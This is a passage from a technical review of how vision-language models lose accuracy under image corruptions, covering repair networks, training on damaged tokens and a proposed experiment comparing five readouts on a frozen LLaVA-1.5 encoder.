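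In the main experiment, the repair network moved corrupted features further from the clean ones. On a sample of GQA images, it lowered their cosine similarity to the clean features from 0.988 to 0.894 and increased the squared error about twelvefold. The poor results in the second row of the table are therefore weak evidence of what a good repair would achieve. A different repair network, which Zhu and colleagues trained on general photographs, brought features closer to the clean ones on ImageNet, but only from 0.983 to 0.984. With that network, the adapted readout reached 59.84 on GQA, about the same as without repair.

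A similarity of 0.988 also means there was little damage to repair. With the frozen readout and unrepaired features, GQA scores ranged from 55.3 under the strongest blur to 61.3 under moderate underexposure, and scores rose as overexposure increased. Most of that variation probably comes from differences between the questions in each group. Only strong blur clearly hurt the score. Adaptation raised the score under strong blur from 55.28 to 56.12, but it raised the score under mild blur by the same amount, so the gap between the two stayed at about 4 points.

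*Beyond Feature Fidelity* shows that how a readout is trained affects its accuracy on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. It does not show that readout training explains why VLMs are more stable than classifiers, because the experiment included no classifier and corruption did little harm.

### Training the language side on damaged tokens

A larger effect appears when the language model learns from damaged tokens too. In Parikh and colleagues' training on noisy and masked tokens, the vision encoder stayed frozen and only the projector and language model learned. Their baselines had the same data and encoder but no damaged tokens. At the strongest severity of noise on the input images, the results were:

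| Model and benchmark | Baseline, clean → noisy | Loss | Trained on damaged tokens, clean → noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 → 57.4 | 4.5 | 63.5 → 60.4 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 33.7 → 29.5 | 4.2 | 36.8 → 35.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 60.2 → 47.3 | 12.9 | 64.6 → 53.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.8 → 34.1 | 47.7 | 83.7 → 36.5 | 47.2 |

Training corrupted tokens, while the test corrupted pixels, so the models had not been trained on the test corruptions. Even with a fixed encoder, the readout's training changed how much accuracy the models lost to noise. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the drop in accuracy hardly changed. The noise may have destroyed the letters before the language model received any tokens, in which case better training could not restore them.

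These results count against the view that nothing after the encoder affects how much damage corruption does. However, they do not isolate the effect of the damaged tokens, because the method also trained the language model to reconstruct the encoder's clean features.

Changes to the language side alone have been tested less carefully. *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?* (Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues) compared four pairs of VLMs before and after further training to follow instructions or match human preferences. The best-matched pair was InternVL2.5 with and without preference training. Under corruption, the preference-trained version made 17% fewer errors on GQA and 42% more on MMBench. The study used only 50 questions per benchmark for this pair and 10 for the others, and the InternVL2.5 accuracies by severity are all multiples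 of 10%, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### The crossed experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments compares several readouts on the same encoder under corruption while matching their clean accuracy and controlling for answers that don't require the image. Such an experiment is feasible with existing models.

The encoder would be the one in LLaVA-1.5, frozen throughout, with five readouts on top of it:

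1. a linear head on the average of the image tokens;
2. a linear head on the summary token;
3. a small attention head, which learns from labels how much weight to give each of the 576 tokens;
4. CLIP's text vectors for the class names, with further training on the labels;
5. LLaVA-1.5's projector and language model, with the projector trained on the same labels written as text.

The attention head is the important addition because it can select tokens but has no language model, which separates the benefit of choosing among tokens from the benefit of language. All readouts would choose from the same list of classes. The VLM would answer by scoring each class name, so no rule for interpreting text could affect the result.

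Each readout would be trained twice, once on clean images only and once on clean images plus copies with noise and JPEG compression. The test would cover all 15 standard corruption types at five severities. Results on blur and weather would show whether training on corrupted copies also helps with corruptions not included in training.

The readouts also need to be compared at equal clean accuracy. A match seems possible, since Zhang, Unell and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with a trained projector was about as accurate on ImageNet as a linear head on its encoder. A safer method is to train each readout on several amounts of labelled data, which gives it a range of clean accuracies. For each corruption, fitting a line to each readout's corrupted accuracy against its clean accuracy then allows a comparison at any clean accuracy the readouts share.

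As a control without an image, every readout would also be tested on a uniform grey picture and, separately, on a picture of a different class. Zhou and colleagues' tests show why this control is needed, since their baseline lost little accuracy when patches were masked but also answered many questions correctly with the wrong image.

The experiments also need enough test images to detect small differences. Suppose that on 10% of the images, corruption makes exactly one of two readouts lose the right answer. The standard error of the difference between their accuracy losses is then about √(0.10/n) for n images, so a 2-point difference is three standard errors with about 2,250 images per condition. Results for individual images would also show whether corruption ruins the same images that a VLM already gets wrong.

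| Result at equal clean accuracy | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| All readouts lose about the same | The VLM's smaller loss came from its lower clean accuracy |
| Linear heads lose more, but catch up after training on corrupted copies, even under blur | Fragile heads |
| The attention head matches the VLM, and the linear heads do not | Evidence spread over tokens, with selection among them |
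| Only the VLM loses less, and it guesses when it has no image | Language or generative training |
| The VLM loses less only on images it gets right without seeing them | Insensitivity |

Testing whether broad pretraining data explains the stability would require repeating the experiment with a second encoder of the same architecture and size, trained on a narrower collection such as ImageNet. If every readout, including the VLM, then lost more accuracy under corruption at the same clean accuracy, the breadth of the encoder's data would be the likely reason. If only the linear heads lost more, the language model would be making up for a weaker encoder.
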